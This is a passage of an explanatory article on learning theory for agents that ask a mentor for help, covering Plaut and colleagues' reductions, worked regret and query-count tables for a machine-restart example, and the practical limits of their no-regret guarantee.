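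- The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. A mentor who restarts the machine up to some unknown temperature belongs to a class with VC dimension 1. Either answer is possible at any one reading, but no limit makes the mentor cool the machine at 0.3 and restart it at 0.7.
- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best predictor without random choices. It is infinite for the temperature rule, because the adversary can keep choosing readings closer and closer to the limit.

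The guarantee requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or both a finite VC dimension and "smooth" situations. Smoothness means that no group of situations is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution, which stops the adversary from choosing situations exactly at the limit. It is an open question whether a finite VC dimension is always enough without smoothness.

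### Random questions and a distance test

In the paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues give a more general version of the method. They start from a standard online learning algorithm and apply three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for another.

The first reduction deals with missing feedback. An algorithm such as Hedge expects to see the right answer in every round. The learner instead asks with probability $k/T$ in each round, and the algorithm learns only from those rounds. They are a random sample, so each one stands for $T/k$ rounds of the run. If the algorithm makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes when it sees $k$ answers in a row, the expected number of mistakes in the whole run is at most

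$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

With a million rounds and about 31,600 random questions, each question represents about 32 rounds, so if the algorithm makes one mistake in the rounds with questions, we can expect about 32 in the whole run. The number can be this low because the mentor's own policy is in the class and fits every answer. If the mentor's policy were outside the class, a typical bound of $\sqrt{k}$ would allow about 5,600 more mistakes than the best policy in the class makes. Plaut and colleagues say bounds of this size are too weak for the later steps.

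The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The learner keeps a record of the unfamiliar situations in which it asked for help and the mentor's answers. In every round, the standard algorithm proposes an action. If the record contains a situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one where the mentor took the same action, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks for help, copies the mentor and adds the answer to the record. The table shows some rounds from a run with $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

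| Reading | Proposed action | Nearest record of that action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | restart | none | The learner asks, and the mentor restarts |
| 0.5004 | restart | 0.0004 away | The learner restarts |
| 0.7200 | restart | 0.2200 away | The learner asks, and the mentor cools |
| 0.7203 | restart | 0.2203 away | The learner asks, and the mentor cools |
| 0.7205 | cool | 0.0002 away | The learner cools |

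At 0.7203 the learner asks for help again, even though it already has an answer from a point only 0.0003 away. In that answer the mentor chose to cool the machine, which is no evidence that a restart is safe. By the last row, the algorithm has corrected its prediction using the answer to a random question.

A mistaken action can pass this test only if the mentor took the same action in a situation within a distance of $\varepsilon$. By local generalization, it then adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. With $L = 1$, the 32 mistakes add at most $32 \times 0.001$, or about 0.03, to the risk over the whole run. The learner asks on the order of $A\,d^n/\varepsilon^n$ questions about unfamiliar situations, where $A$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the greatest distance between any two situations in the run. For the machine, this is about 2,000 questions, far fewer than the number of random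 ones.

### How total regret can fall as the horizon grows

Total regret can go to zero as the horizon grows, even though it is a sum of losses and never falls during a run. A learner with a longer horizon is stricter from the first round, so it ends the run with a lower total.

In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues set $k = T^{3/4}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/2}$. The table again assumes that $L = 1$ and that the standard algorithm makes one mistake in the rounds with random questions.

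| Horizon | Random questions | Mistakes in the run | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

When the horizon becomes 100 times as long, the learner makes about three times as many mistakes, but each can do only a tenth as much harm. The learner asks more questions in total, but the share of rounds in which it asks falls from 10% to 1%.

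This works only if the learner knows the horizon. Plaut and colleagues write that standard "doubling tricks", which restart an algorithm with a longer horizon whenever the old one runs out, remove this requirement. These tricks work for sublinear regret, but they can't work for a total that goes to zero, because a learner that doesn't know the horizon behaves the same way in its first 10,000 rounds whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or 100 million, and any extra risk from those rounds stays in the total. Kosoy's reply about linear regret depends on the same fact.

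### From survival to reward

The third reduction uses the same algorithm in a multichain MDP, where the learner has to earn reward as well as survive. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a state at distance $\varepsilon$, the probabilities of the next state change by at most $L\varepsilon$ in total.

In the example with a million rounds, each mistake therefore has at most a 0.001 chance of sending the learner somewhere that the mentor's action would not have led. With 32 mistakes, the chance that it ever leaves the mentor's course in this way is at most about 0.032. If it does, it may fall into a trap and lose up to 1 in every remaining round, so the expected loss is at most about 32,000. This is the state-based part of the regret. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, the action-based part is no more than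 the total safety regret, which is the added risk in the table. In general,

$$\text{MDP regret} \;\le\; (T+1)\times\text{total safety regret}$$

This is why the safety regret has to go to zero. If it stayed at 0.1 for every horizon, the formula would allow an MDP regret of $0.1T$, which is linear. Even a sublinear bound allows rare disasters. An expected regret of 32,000 over a million rounds could mean that 3% of runs lose nearly everything.

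A safety guarantee implies high reward, which may be surprising because a learner can survive in many MDPs by doing nothing and earning nothing. The implication holds because the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including some for which doing nothing is catastrophic. Since the learner never sees the payoffs, it can't adapt to one function at the expense of another, and its behaviour has to satisfy them all.

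In their introduction, Plaut and colleagues describe their result as, to their knowledge, the first no-regret guarantee for multichain MDPs with an infinite state space. Their conclusion omits "with an infinite state space", but the narrower claim is the accurate one, because they acknowledge that Kosoy and Maillard's group had each already proved regret bounds for finite multichain MDPs. They also say that both bounds grow linearly with the number of states, but the bound in Kosoy's theorem has no explicit factor of this kind. It grows roughly as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses.

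Kosoy's learner sees its rewards and can do much better than a mediocre mentor. The learner in Plaut and colleagues' paper sees no rewards and is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor.

### How many questions the learner asks

In $n$ dimensions, the bounds on MDP regret and on the number of questions both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

up to constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. The table shows what this means for a million rounds if one leaves out all those factors.

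| Dimensions | Questions | Share of rounds | Distance that counts as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 0.28 |

The added risk is also of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so the third column gives its values too. In 10 dimensions, the learner asks for help in more than half of all rounds and may still add about 53 percentage points of risk. Dividing both figures by 10 would require a run $10^{22}$ times as long.

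The learner in the earlier paper asks for help more often. Its rate of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ gives 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in 10. But its total regret falls faster, to about 0.01 instead of 0.03 in one dimension.

The factors that the table leaves out make the bound worse. If situations are spread over a 10-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the greatest distance between two situations is about 3.2, and its tenth power is 100,000. With two actions, the bound on questions about unfamiliar situations exceeds the number of rounds until the horizon reaches about $10^{58}$. The theorem therefore does not show that the learner would become self-sufficient in any real run.

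These numbers come from the need to cover the whole space with questions, so a learner may do better if the situations it encounters stay in a small part of that space. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner initial data so that it wouldn't have to cover the space by asking, which could significantly improve the bounds. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### What the guarantee requires of the mentor and the designer

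The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 10% chance of disaster over a million rounds, the learner in the one-dimensional example may have a chance of about 13%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts, which is hard for a backup driver at high speed. And the mentor can't pass on knowledge it lacks. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy shows that when the mentor has only beliefs about the world, the learner approaches the best behaviour according to those beliefs, which may be wrong.

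In both papers by Plaut's group, the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the learner knows. A tired doctor who treats identical cases differently doesn't follow such a policy. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor in 1% of a million rounds, the learner can make about 10,000 mistakes. If each mistake can add as much as 0.001 to the risk, the bound on total risk is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

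A larger class is more likely to include the mentor's policy, but it makes the computation harder. The algorithm approximates the class with a finite list of policies and updates a weight for each policy. For a class with VC dimension 10 and a run of a million rounds, the bound on the length of this list is about $10^{76}$.

For the distance test, the learner must know exactly how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in its record. It doesn't have to know $L$ or how to describe situations as points. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If a detector overestimates a distance, the learner asks an unnecessary question. If it estimates 0.001 when the true distance is 0.5, a single mistake can add 0.5 to the risk, although the theorem's bound for the whole run was about 0.03.

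Anyone relying on the bound also needs an estimate of $L$, though the learner doesn't. With $L = 100$ instead of 1, the bound on added risk in the one-dimensional example rises to about 3.2 and no longer rules anything out. Lowering it to 1% would take a horizon of about $10^{16}$ rounds.

Finally, the learner has to observe everything that matters. Two stalled machines can both read 0.5 even though one has a cracked bearing. The distance between their readings is zero, so the learner treats the damaged machine as familiar and restarts it without asking. A mentor who could see the crack would have prevented the restart.
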